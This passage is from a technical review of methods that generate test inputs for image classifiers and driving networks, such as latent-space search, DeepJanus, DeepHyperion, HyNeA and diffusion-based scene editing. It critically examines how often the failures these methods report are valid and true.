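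BigGAN took about 0.02 seconds to generate an ImageNet picture, while Stable Diffusion took nearly two seconds. If the program generates pictures one at a time, the average number of rounds implies about 12 minutes of generation per true pizza failure for Stable Diffusion and one minute for BigGAN. But people would have to check 2.3 BigGAN failures to find a true one, and only 1.2 from Stable Diffusion, so the better choice depends on whether computing time or human time is scarcer.

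### Why labels drift

The fitness function doesn't measure whether the picture still shows the expected class. It falls whenever the network's score for that class drops relative to the others, so the search can easily lower it by turning a 4 into a well-drawn 9. A flawless classifier would change its answer only when the picture's true class changed, so every failure reported on valid pictures would be false. The share of reported failures that are true therefore depends on the network as well as the generator, because a more accurate network makes fewer mistakes for the search to find.

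Suppose a straight path through latent space runs from a 4 at position 0 to a 9 at position 1. The network switches to "9" at 0.50, but people still see a 4 until 0.55, so the true failures lie between these points. A search that moves in steps of 0.05 always produces a picture in that range. With steps of 0.20, the first picture the network labels "9" could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70, so only about a quarter of the reported failures would be true.

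The search can also miss mistakes. If the network switches at 0.60 instead, it labels the pictures between 0.55 and 0.60 as 4s, although people see 9s. The generator doesn't report these mistakes because the network's answer matches the seed's label. At 0.60 the network starts to answer 9, which is correct, and the generator reports a failure.

The diffusion results on SVHN fit this account of step size. With the smaller starting step, diffusion produced 66 reported failures, of which 26 were valid and 15 true. The larger step raised the reported failures to 95 but cut the true ones to 4. Over all tasks and generators, however, the share of true failures fell only from 38% to 33% with the larger step, and on MNIST it rose from 23% to 32%. Maryam and colleagues are therefore right that larger steps don't consistently harm validity or labels, but their SVHN results are a reason to check for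 such harm before adopting the larger step.

A tighter limit on the total change might help more. All 20 pizza images from Dunn and colleagues' method (called Feature Perturbations in Riccio and Tonella's audit) kept their label, but 42 of the 86 valid pizza images from Maryam and colleagues' BigGAN search lost theirs. Dunn and colleagues' search follows the gradient and increases the change slowly, so it probably stops closer to the seed than a search that relies on random noise. But 20 images is a small sample, and the networks under test may have differed.

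### Pulling latent codes towards the average

Truncation keeps a generator closer to typical pictures by moving each latent vector towards the average vector:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1,$$

where $w$ is the original vector, $\bar{w}$ is the average and $\psi$ sets how much of the difference remains. If a coordinate is 2.0 and its average is 0.5, then $\psi = 0.6$ moves it to 1.4.

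In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Giorgi Merabishvili and colleagues measured how this affects tests from Mimicry. Two assessors judged 25 failures for each setting. The table shows how many they accepted and how much the accepted images differed from each other, measured by perceptual distance.

| $\psi$ | MNIST, accepted of 25 | MNIST, diversity | CIFAR-10, accepted of 25 | CIFAR-10, diversity |
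|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no truncation) | 11 | 0.194 | 13 | 0.424 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.224 | 13 | 0.404 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 16 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.190 | 15 | 0.406 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 17 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 16 | 0.338 |

On MNIST, truncation at $\psi = 0.6$ raised acceptance but reduced diversity by about a fifth. The change on CIFAR-10 was only four pictures, which could easily be chance. On FashionMNIST, the assessors accepted at least 23 of 25 pictures without truncation and at every fixed truncation level, so there was little to improve.

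The lost diversity matters because a generator confined to typical digits will keep exposing the same few weaknesses. Merabishvili and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive version that uses only as much truncation as each seed needs to pass the initial check. On MNIST, it produced 15 accepted failures from 161 seeds, compared with 20 from 455 at a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6, and had the highest diversity of all, at 0.252. It brought no clear benefit on CIFAR-10, where 255 seeds gave 13 accepted failures.

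They also found that truncation can produce failures without blending classes. The program lowers $\psi$ in steps until the network changes its answer. One MNIST picture was unreadable at $\psi = 1.00$ but had become a readable digit at 0.55, and the network misclassified it. The assessors accepted 19 of 25 such failures on MNIST and all 25 on FashionMNIST, from only 93 seeds. Unlike most searches, this one moves towards typical pictures as it looks for a failure, so finding a failure doesn't conflict with keeping the picture readable.

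### Changing one feature at a time

Chen and colleagues try to identify which feature changed before deciding the right answer. Their tool, DETECT, alters StyleGAN's 9,088 style channels. Each channel is a number that tends to control one visible feature, such as a person's glasses or eyebrows. DETECT uses gradients to find the channels that most affect the network's score, then shifts them one at a time. For each shift, a vision-language model receives the original picture, the changed one and a map of the differences, and classifies the change as relevant to the task or not. A majority vote over several pictures determines how DETECT treats the channel.

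If a network detects glasses, changing the eyebrows in a picture should not affect its output. The original label still applies, and a large change in the network's score is evidence that it relies on the wrong feature. If changing a channel adds or removes glasses, the original label may no longer be right, so the vision-language model labels the new picture to avoid counting a correct prediction as a failure.

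Chen and colleagues used DETECT to compare two glasses detectors that were both over 99% accurate. For one, 65% of the influential channels concerned glasses, compared with only 41% for the other. The second network reacted more to features such as face width and lighting, which its accuracy had not revealed. A 40% drop in the score was enough for a channel to count as influential, even if the answer stayed correct, so these are not all failures in the usual sense.

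In a comparison on the glasses task, DETECT took 1.3 seconds per test and Mimicry took 97. DETECT's images stayed much closer to their originals, with a structural similarity of 0.73 compared with 0.42 for Mimicry. On a car detector, Mimicry got closer to the decision boundary than DETECT did. An image's true label is less likely to change if the image stays close to the original, but structural similarity doesn't measure how many tests are valid.

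The channels don't separate features perfectly. If a channel usually changes the eyebrows but occasionally removes the glasses, the majority vote will classify the channel as irrelevant, and DETECT will mislabel the few pictures in which the glasses disappeared. For dog breeds, Chen and colleagues left out the relevance check because a general vision-language model can't reliably judge such fine distinctions. Without it, DETECT treats any change of predicted breed as misbehaviour, even if the altered dog looks like a different breed.

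## Can a hand-built model of the input keep every test valid?

A model-based generator changes a description of the input designed by an engineer, such as the outline of a digit or the centre line of a road, and a separate program turns the result into pixels. The engineer can also write rules for the description, and the generator discards any change that breaks one. In a latent space, nobody chooses what the coordinates control, so a search can turn a 4 into a 9 while every picture along the way looks plausible.

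### One change to a digit

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced DeepJanus, which later became one of the five generators in their audit. It changes a handwritten digit as follows:

1. A tracing program makes the picture pure black and white, removes specks and fits smooth curves to the outline of the stroke.
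2. DeepJanus picks one of the points that define the curves and moves it by a small random amount, between 0.01 and 0.6 in the experiments.
3. A graphics library turns the drawing back into a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels.
4. If the picture hasn't changed, or the drawing breaks a rule, DeepJanus tries another move.

Most pieces of the outline are Bézier curves of the form

$$B(t) = (1-t)^3 P_0 + 3(1-t)^2 t\, C_1 + 3(1-t)t^2 C_2 + t^3 P_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

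where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the ends and the control points $C_1$ and $C_2$ pull the curve towards them. If the unit is one pixel, moving $C_1$ by 0.6 shifts the curve by at most 0.27 of a pixel, a third of the way along. The stroke becomes slightly fatter or thinner there and the background stays black. DeepJanus therefore can't produce the grey noise that DLFuzz adds. But small moves add up over the 4,000 rounds of a search, and Riccio and Tonella describe no limit on the total change to a digit.

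### One change to a road

For driving, the input is a simulated road with two lanes of fixed width, surrounded by grass, on a clear day. Its centre line is a Catmull–Rom spline, a smooth curve through a list of control points. Each seed road has ten control points, 25 metres apart. DeepJanus moves one point by up to 6 metres, the BeamNG driving simulator builds the new road, and the network steers a car along it. The road must start and end at different points, fit inside a fixed square, and not cross itself.

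Suppose four neighbouring control points lie in a straight line and DeepJanus moves the second one sideways by $s$ metres. The tightest part of the new bend has a radius of about $125/s$ metres. A shift of 6 metres gives a radius of 21 metres, and another 6 metres in the same direction reduces it to 10 metres. Both roads can satisfy all three rules, but American highway guidelines recommend a radius of at least 14 metres (47 feet) at 15 miles per hour, the car's speed in these simulations. DeepJanus doesn't enforce this minimum. Riccio and Tonella applied it afterwards to decide which generated roads were valid.

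### The frontier of behaviours

DeepJanus looks for the frontier of behaviours, which consists of pairs of similar inputs where the network handles one correctly and fails on the other. Let $e(m)$ be positive when the network handles input $m$ correctly and negative when it fails. For a digit, it is the expected label's lead over its closest rival. For a road, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane. For each pair $x = (m_1, m_2)$, the search maximises $f_1$ and minimises $f_2$:

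$$f_1(x) = \text{spars}(x, A) - k\,\text{dist}(m_1, m_2),$$

$$f_2(x) = \begin{cases} e(m_1)\,e(m_2) & \text{if this is positive,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the archive of pairs found so far, $\text{spars}(x, A)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest pair in it, and $k$ is a weight. The first function is higher for pairs that are unlike earlier ones but whose members are close together. The second moves pairs towards the point where the network starts to fail. If the two leads are 0.30 and 0.10, the product is 0.03. If a mutation lowers the second lead to −0.02, the pair straddles the frontier and scores −1. Once both members fail, the product is positive again, so moving further past the frontier doesn't improve the score.

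The frontier's location is evidence of how good the network is. For a perfect digit classifier, the failing member of each pair would be unreadable or would show another digit. If a network starts to fail on clear, ordinary 5s, its frontier lies well inside the valid region, and users are likely to encounter such failures.

Riccio and Tonella tested this by training a strong and a weak version of each network. They trained the weak digit classifier with a poorly chosen learning rate, and the weak driving network on a single road shaped like a sine wave.

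| Network | Quality | Failing inputs checked | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong digit classifier | 99.11% accuracy | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| Weak digit classifier | 84.34% accuracy | 90 | 82 (91%) |
| Strong driving network | trained on 30 varied roads | 142 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Weak driving network | trained on one road | 229 | 56 (24%) |

For the digits, 20 crowdworkers named the digit in each picture, with one worker per picture, and rated their confidence from −2 to 2. A picture counted as valid if the worker named the seed's digit, so the percentages are closer to shares of true failures than to validity rates. With only one worker per picture and no "not a digit" option, it is unclear how many of the 21 rejected pictures from the strong network were unreadable and how many clearly showed another digit. The workers' average confidence in the accepted pictures was 1.52 for the weak network but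 only 0.46 for the strong one, which is below "quite confident". If validity required a confident label, considerably fewer than 69 would pass.

In a second survey, pairs of workers compared failing digits from the two networks. Both workers found the weak network's digit easier to recognise in 77 of 100 comparisons, and the strong network's in four.

Riccio and Tonella also tried to compare frontiers without human judges, by measuring the failing inputs' average distance from a simple reference digit in a computer font. The average was 10.60 for the strong network and 10.33 for the weak one. The difference is statistically significant but tiny for two networks whose error rates differ by a factor of about 18, perhaps partly because the distance includes how far the original handwriting already was from the font. The frontier seems to be much more informative when people judge which of its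 inputs are valid.

### Did the rules keep the roads valid?

By Riccio and Tonella's own standard, 314 of the 371 failing roads (85%) were invalid, although all of them had passed the generator's rules. A rule excludes only the fault it describes, and none of the three rules covered sharp bends. Adding the minimum radius to the generator would have been easy, but it would have defeated the purpose, because a tester who wants to know whether failures begin inside or outside the valid region has to let the search generate invalid roads too.

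The guideline is cautious, however. The tightest bends on the strong network's invalid roads had an average radius of 37 feet. Taking such a bend at 15 miles per hour requires a sideways acceleration of about 0.4 g, which is uncomfortable but normally within the grip of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt. Highway engineers should not build these roads, but many are probably still drivable. If the car's design domain includes car parks or mountain hairpins, some of the 141 failures that the guideline excludes are real defects.

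### Filling a map of features

A list of failing roads doesn't show which property of a road causes the failures. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same digit and road models and sorts its tests into a map whose axes are features that people can understand. On one digit map, the axes are how bold the stroke is and how broken it is. Of the inputs found so far with a given combination, each cell holds the one that the network misclassified most clearly or, if it misclassified none, came closest to misclassifying.

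The search picks a random filled cell, mutates its input and measures the new input's features. The new input goes into the cell matching those features if that cell is empty or if the network does worse on the new input than on the one already there. Because the search picks cells at random, it spreads across the map instead of concentrating on the worst failures.

Three of the researchers chose the axes by rating 630 real digits and looking for measurements that agreed with their ratings. The number of bright pixels correlated at 0.67 with boldness, and the distance between separate parts of the stroke correlated at 0.90 with how broken it looked. Their measure of tilt reached only 0.43. They dropped smoothness, whose best measurement reached only 0.05. For roads, the features include the radius of the sharpest bend, the number of turns, and how close the car drives to the edge of its lane.

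In one-hour runs on digits, DeepHyperion reported an average of 1,163 to 7,292 failures, depending on the map, compared with 43 for DeepJanus and 111 for DLFuzz. DeepJanus discards pairs that are too similar to better ones in its archive, which may explain part of the gap. DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 distinct cells on every digit map. The maps also suggest causes of failure. Thin digits that lean left failed particularly often, but the correlation for tilt is weak, which is a reason to look at the images before accepting that explanation.

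Zohdinasab and colleagues argue that changing a model of the input keeps tests within the valid domain. For digits, the only rule on the drawing itself is that control points must stay inside the 28-by-28 grid, and a scribble can meet that rule. They acknowledge that some bold 5s in the map could be read as a 6 or a 9 because part of the stroke closes into a circle. Trying to fill every cell of the map also pushes the search towards the boldest and most broken digits, where such confusion is most likely. Nobody asked people to label the results, so the number of cells where the network made a true mistake is unknown.

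The road maps are easier to interpret. When one of the axes is the sharpest bend, a tester can draw a line at 47 feet and count only the failures on the valid side. If the design domain changes, the tester can move the line without running another search.

### Aiming at one cell

A developer may know that users are starting to submit inputs with a particular combination of features, and want many failures of that kind. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) searches for failures in a chosen cell. It measures how far an input is from the target by counting cells along each axis and adding the counts. For example, if each cell is 20 pixels wide and the target covers 80 to 100 bright pixels, a digit with 130 is two cells away on that axis. The most successful version of the search reduces this distance while looking for misclassifications and variety.

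Over nine target cells, DeepAtash found an average of 15.96 failing digits on target in an hour, compared with 1.37 for DeepHyperion. DeepAtash found failures in all three of the target cells that DeepHyperion had never filled.

DeepAtash adds a rule to protect both validity and the label. The distance between a changed digit and its seed, calculated from the differences between their pixels, must be less than 2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this allows fewer than four pixels to switch between black and white, or fewer than 16 to change by half the range. This limit suits vector drawings better than fog, because changes to a vector drawing affect only the edges of the stroke. Zohdinasab and colleagues inspected a set of tests and found that all were valid and had kept their label, but they don't give the size of the set. A change within the limit might still close the small gap that separates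 some 5s from a 6.

DeepAtash takes the same approach to film reviews, which a network classifies as positive or negative. It replaces words with synonyms, adds a synonym after an adjective, or repeats a sentence. The rule used in the experiments limits how far the number of positive and negative words can change, but it doesn't check whether a synonym makes sense in its sentence.

Driving tests needed a further change, because every candidate road requires a slow simulation. In *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024), the original DeepAtash found no failures in or near any of three target cells. The new version uses linear regression to predict the car's behavior from the shape of the road, and simulates only the roads that seem likely to land near the target. Over eight targets, it found an average of 3.8 failures on target in ten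 hours, compared with 0.06 for an improved DeepHyperion. It kept the same three rules for roads, so a tester can still target a cell of roads with so many bends that no highway engineer would build them.

### What a drawing leaves out

A model of the input can preserve only what it describes. A vector outline describes nearly everything that matters in an MNIST digit, but SVHN house numbers also have colours, textured walls and neighbouring digits, which the outline leaves out. In Riccio and Tonella's audit, DeepJanus's house numbers therefore came out black and white, and few of the readable ones kept their seed's label. Tracing the outline may have caused some of these label changes, because turning a blurred photograph into pure black and white can merge a digit with its surroundings before the search has changed anything.

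The audit had no hand-built input model for ImageNet, and Zohdinasab and colleagues name the need for such a model as the main limitation of their method. They suggest using a GAN where building a model by hand would take too much work. A GAN would replace the hand-written description, though, and bring back the problem of labels drifting during latent search.

### Simulators and the reality gap

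Simulators are the most detailed hand-built models of inputs. A simulator's scene description can cover traffic, weather and the car's own sensors, and it usually includes the position of every object, so a tester can work out the right answer from the description alone. But a sensible description can still produce a picture that no camera would record.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. A simulation that is easier than the real road can hide failures, and artefacts in a simulation can cause failures that would never happen on a real road. The paper compares a real camera frame with a simulated one and points out differences in the overall look of the image, the model of the car, the road markings and the depiction of road users. Most of the studies are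 poorly suited to showing whether such differences change the result of a test, because only 61 of the 235 measured more than one of the relevant kinds of difference, such as sensor images and driving behaviour.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to separate the causes with a small physical car and a digital copy of it. They ran two driving systems on matching indoor tracks with obstacles, in four set-ups:

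| Set-up | Car's movement | Sensor input |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

Differences in sensor input affected driving behaviour more than differences in how the car moved. Tests that feed simulated images to a real car can therefore still predict real failures poorly. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and was the only one of the three alternatives that reproduced the real failures. The simulated tracks already used detailed photographs of the actual floors, so a more generic simulator might do worse. The results come from a small car driving indoors, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that tests on scaled-down vehicles don't by themselves establish what full-size cars will do.

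Riccio and Tonella trained both driving networks in the DeepJanus study on images from the BeamNG simulator, so the tests used the same kind of images the networks had learned from. The failures are real failures of the simulated car, but it is uncertain whether a network trained on camera images would leave the lane on the same roads. If such a network were tested in a simulator, the rendering itself could cause the failure. Some researchers use diffusion models to make simulated frames look more realistic. Mixed reality avoids most of the problem by keeping the real camera image, but it requires a physical track. Lambertenghi and colleagues found it impractical to build many tracks by hand, so this set-up can't support a search that tries hundreds of road shapes.

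## Can diffusion and text-to-image models supply realistic tests?

A tester can ask a text-to-image model for a desert road or a bald man wearing glasses without building a model of either. In the comparison by Maryam and colleagues, Stable Diffusion produced more true failures than a VAE or a GAN on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though many of its reported failures were still false. Whether a generated test keeps its expected answer depends largely on which parts of the picture the tester can hold fixed.

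### What each control holds fixed

A prompt describes the content of a picture but leaves the layout open, so the same prompt with different starting noise gives a different scene. The guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt steers each denoising step. In the usual scheme, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two predictions:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}),$$

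where $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the model uses the prompted prediction as it is, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Maryam and colleagues warn that high values can reduce variety and sometimes quality.

Other controls start from an existing picture. An instruction-editing model takes the picture and a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting repaints only part of a picture, which the tester marks with a mask. ControlNet adds a second network that steers the diffusion model with a drawing of the wanted layout, such as a map of edges or a segmentation map (which gives the class of every pixel, such as road or car). As Weissl and colleagues describe it, the output of each controlled block becomes

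$$z^{(j)} = F_j\big(z^{(j-1)}\big) + \gamma\, G_j\big(z^{(j-1)} + \phi(c)\big),$$

where $F_j$ is a block of the original model, $G_j$ is a block of the added network, $\phi(c)$ is the encoded drawing and $\gamma$ is the strength of the control. The original model's weights stay frozen, and $\gamma = 0$ switches the control off.

| Control | What the tester supplies | What stays fixed | What can change |
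|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description | The described content, if the model obeys | Layout, viewpoint and anything the prompt leaves out |
| Editing instruction | A picture and a command | Roughly, the picture's structure | Any pixel |
| Inpainting | A picture, a mask and a prompt | Every pixel in the protected region | Everything else |
| Edge map | Outlines, usually from a picture | Roughly, the position of the outlines | Colour, texture and lighting |
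| Segmentation map | A class for every pixel | Roughly, the shape and position of each region | The appearance of each region |

Only inpainting keeps any part of the image exactly unchanged. Editing instructions are the least dependable of the controls that start from a picture. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-1.0 and 1.5 often redrew the whole scene instead of transforming it in place. Objects shifted, and in one example the bottle caps had new designs. A tester who wants to add fog to a road can't assume that such a model will leave the road where it was.

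### Adapting a control network to one test

An ordinary ControlNet learns from a large set of pictures, each with a prompt and a matching control drawing. That is awkward for testing, because nobody has a collection of drawings that show how to make a particular network fail. HyNeA, the tool that Weissl and colleagues built, trains a small control network separately for each test:

1. The diffusion model generates a picture of the requested class from random noise. HyNeA goes on only if the network under test recognises the class.
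2. HyNeA copies some of the diffusion model's blocks into a control network. It connects them through layers whose weights start at zero, so at first they have no effect.
3. A small trainable layer converts the output of the network under test into a control signal of the right shape.
4. The diffusion model generates the picture again under this control, and the program calculates a loss.
5. The program follows the gradient of the loss back through the network under test and all the denoising steps, and adjusts only the control network.
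6. It repeats the last two steps until the network under test gives the wrong answer, for at most 2,500 rounds.

For a classifier, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert X - X_0 \rVert_F + \Big(-\hat{y}_t + \log \sum_{c} e^{\hat{y}_c}\Big),$$

where $X_0$ is the first picture, $X$ is the current one, $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, and $t$ is the wrong label that the tester wants to provoke. The first term grows with the difference in pixels. The second shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label.

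HyNeA therefore needs no control drawings or examples of earlier failures. It still needs a diffusion model trained on suitable pictures and access to the gradients of the network under test. In the driving experiment, it also used an existing ControlNet trained on segmented road scenes.

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which blends the latent coordinates of two classes, and with the diffusion search by Maryam and colleagues. The comparison covered ten ImageNet classes, ten facial attributes such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses", and object detection in road scenes.

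| Measure | HyNeA | Mimicry | Diffusion search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet tests that changed the network's answer | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| Face tests that changed the answer | 100% | 1% | 47% |
| Road detections whose class changed | 100% | Not run | 72% |
| ImageNet: judgments that the class was still present | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| ImageNet: "unsure" answers | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet: realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
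| Different ImageNet pictures that people judged | 20 | 20 | 4 |

On ImageNet, about four in five of the failures HyNeA reported were true failures, compared with about a quarter for Mimicry. The difference is large enough to believe, even though only 20 people took part and their agreement was modest. The figure for the diffusion search is much weaker evidence because it comes from only four images, two of teddy bears and two of pizza. On the same two classes, Maryam and colleagues' own judges had accepted 109 of 160 reported failures (68%).

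The perfect score on faces should be treated with more caution, because people judged only the ImageNet pictures. Weissl and colleagues say HyNeA can make an attribute appear or disappear, which would also change the correct label.

HyNeA also resembles a pixel-level attack because it follows the tested network's gradient while penalising changes to pixels. The diffusion model limits the images it can produce, but a control network with many weights might still add fine textures that make the tested network fail and mean nothing to people. An easy check would be to blur or compress the images slightly and see whether the failures persist.

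The method is about as fast as competing methods. An ImageNet test took 64 to 98 seconds on average, depending on the network, versus 109 to 121 for Mimicry. It ran the network under test only about 25 times per test, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry, but each run involves working back through the whole diffusion process.

### Turning a written requirement into tests

HyNeA has to preserve the label of its first picture. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the expected answer from a written requirement of the form "If [condition], then the network shall [behaviour]". One example, based on Virginia's traffic law, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The condition becomes the prompt for the image generator, and the behaviour becomes a check on the output, in this case that the acceleration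 is zero or negative.

The requirement is deliberately weaker than the law. Ten metres is closer than the law allows in any case, and the requirement doesn't oblige the network to brake. Any network that breaks the requirement therefore also breaks the law, though a network can meet the requirement and still drive badly.

Prompting alone gave poor tests. FLUX.1-dev, a large text-to-image model, drew road scenes that roughly fitted the condition, but the camera height varied and some cars faced the wrong way. Mozumder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model in three stages:

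1. A program labels each training picture with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "very thick" for a digit or "within 10 meters" for a vehicle. Depending on the dataset, it uses measurements of the digit, the simulator's description of the scene, or a vision-language model's answers to yes-or-no questions.
2. The program selects the pictures that meet the condition and uses them to train a small set of extra weights for FLUX. This took between 52 and 83 minutes per requirement on average, depending on the dataset.
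3. The fine-tuned model generates new pictures from the condition, and the program checks the network's output on each one.

The experiments covered 23 requirements for digits, faces, simulated driving and ImageNet animals. For digits and driving, fine-tuning reduced the Kernel Inception Distance from real training pictures by 75% on average. For faces it made almost no difference, probably because FLUX's training data already included a huge number of them. According to separate classifiers, 91.9% of the digit, face and driving pictures met their condition, though the average for driving was 82.3%. Training one set of weights for all the requirements made the pictures match their conditions less closely.

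The tests exposed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements in the main experiment. Mozumder and colleagues then inspected 30 failures in each of the ten cases where more than a tenth of the tests had failed, and reported false-positive rates below 11.5%. That sounds low, but they calculated the rate as a share of all tests, including those that the network passed:

$$\text{reported rate} = (\text{share of tests that fail}) \times (\text{share of failures that break the condition}).$$

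One requirement was that the car must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The reported failure rate was 11.3%, but all 30 failures the researchers inspected were false, because each picture showed a vehicle within 10 metres and the network was right not to accelerate. When they removed pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the fine-tuning data, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that failure was also false.

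The same calculation may make the ImageNet results look better than they are. Mozumder and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 2.3% for the requirement about insects, where at most 6.3% of tests failed. If they used the same formula, more than a third of those failures were false positives.

A failure can also come from a badly written requirement. The driving network very often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, but in the inspected failures the light was far down the road, where a driver might not need to brake yet. Some of the insect failures showed a moth on a daisy, which the network labelled as a flower. These failures are still useful to a developer, who needs to improve the braking requirement and decide which object the insect network should label. The most convincing failures were images of people plainly wearing glasses that the network missed.

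### Redrawing what a simulated car sees

The driving network in those experiments gave one answer per picture. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether redrawn scenery makes a simulated car crash or leave its lane. A program changes the weather, season or surroundings in each frame from the simulated camera and passes the new frame to the network. The network's steering command then moves the car in the original simulator, so the physics stays the same. The study leaves out rain and snow because slippery roads call for different driving.

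They compared three ways to edit a frame. The first used an editing instruction. The second used inpainting, with a mask from the simulator to protect the road. The third inpainted the frame and then refined the whole picture with a ControlNet that followed the original edges. This refinement makes the road blend in better but allows it to change.

A checker runs a segmentation network on the frames from before and after the edit, scores how well the two road regions match from 0 to 1, and rejects the edit if the score is below 0.9. It rejected about 48% of the instruction edits, under 1% of the inpainted frames and 12% of the refined ones.

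To evaluate the checker, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of frames, half of which it had accepted, and asked whether the road was the same. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Checker rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper gives the false-acceptance rate as 3%, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. The checker accepted 3 of the 23 edits that people considered wrong, or 13%. A tester will probably care most about the share of bad edits among those that pass, which was 3 of 51, or 6%, and could plausibly be as high as 16%. If the same error rates apply to instruction edits alone, the checker reduced the share of bad ones from about 30% to 6%.

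Diffusion models were too slow for long drives and drew neighbouring frames inconsistently. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a CycleGAN, a faster network that translates pictures from one style to another, to imitate each combination of edit and condition. This reduced the time per frame from about one or two seconds to 12 milliseconds. Inpainting guarantees that the road stays unchanged, but the CycleGAN redraws the whole frame, so only the checker guards against changes to the road. The people in the study had also judged frames from the diffusion models, not from the CycleGAN.

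Four lane-keeping networks each drove under nine conditions with all three kinds of edit, which makes 108 runs. The cars left the road or hit something 600 times:

| Kind of edit | Familiar conditions (sunny, summer, afternoon) | In between (autumn, desert, winter) | Unfamiliar (dust storm, forest, night) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
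| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The simulator's own weather and lighting produced 31 failures. The paper's claim of 20 times as many failures is based on these totals and does not adjust for the number of runs that produced each.

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction edits, which people rated as the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the unrealistic look may itself have caused the networks to fail. Familiar conditions, such as a sunny afternoon, serve as a rough control because they should be easy for these cars. The cars still failed 69 times in those 36 runs, so the redrawing probably caused some of these failures. The 189 failures with the two inpainting methods are better evidence that the networks depend on scenery that shouldn't affect steering.

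In a smaller trial with city traffic, a more advanced driving system ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles in redrawn scenes, but did neither in the original ones. The checker also compared traffic lights, signs, vehicles and pedestrians in this trial, but a segmentation map doesn't show the colour of a traffic light, only its position. If the CycleGAN dulled the red or turned it green, the frame could still pass the check, and driving on would not be the system's mistake.

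### The generator's own habits

A diffusion model has its own training distribution, and its pictures differ systematically from photographs. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) compared 1,712 photographs with synthetic versions made from their captions. The synthetic pictures had cleaner low-light scenes and less of a documentary look. A tester who asks for a road at night may therefore get a cleaner picture than a cheap camera would record, and miss the failures that sensor noise causes.

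*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that classifiers trained only on generated images did well on new images from the same generator but badly on real ones. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy was 79.6% on generated images and 45.5% on real ones. With the much newer Qwen model, it was 97.9% and 9.9%. This is probably because each generator draws its classes in a few typical ways that make them easy to tell apart. The experiment concerned training, but the same lack of variety would make ordinary generated images too easy as tests.

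Generated scenes can also be harder than real ones if their designers make them unusual. In *What's in Common?* (2025), vision-language models generally did worse on synthetic scenes, some of which had green marble backgrounds or a rubber duck as large as a remote control. The difficulty of a synthetic test set is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how a network would do on photographs.

Rare conditions are a problem for fine-tuning too, because it needs some examples to learn from. The method still worked when Mozumder and colleagues chose feature combinations that occurred in under 1% of the digit and face pictures, which left fewer than 300 examples for some requirements. But if the training data contain no overturned lorries, fine-tuning on them can't teach the generator what one looks like from the car's camera, and the tester has to rely on whatever the generator learned elsewhere.

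### Do the failures recur on real pictures?

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used a vision-language model to caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the captions to four recent image generators. Three generators recreated the whole set and the fourth recreated 1,000 pictures. A classifier could tell the real pictures from the synthetic ones almost perfectly, although many of the synthetic ones look like photographs to people.

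The researchers also trained 90 networks on synthetic pictures alone and measured their errors on both synthetic and real pictures. For each generator, networks that made more errors on synthetic pictures also tended to make more on real ones. With Qwen-Image, the error rate on synthetic pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in the error rate on real ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank networks with generated tests.

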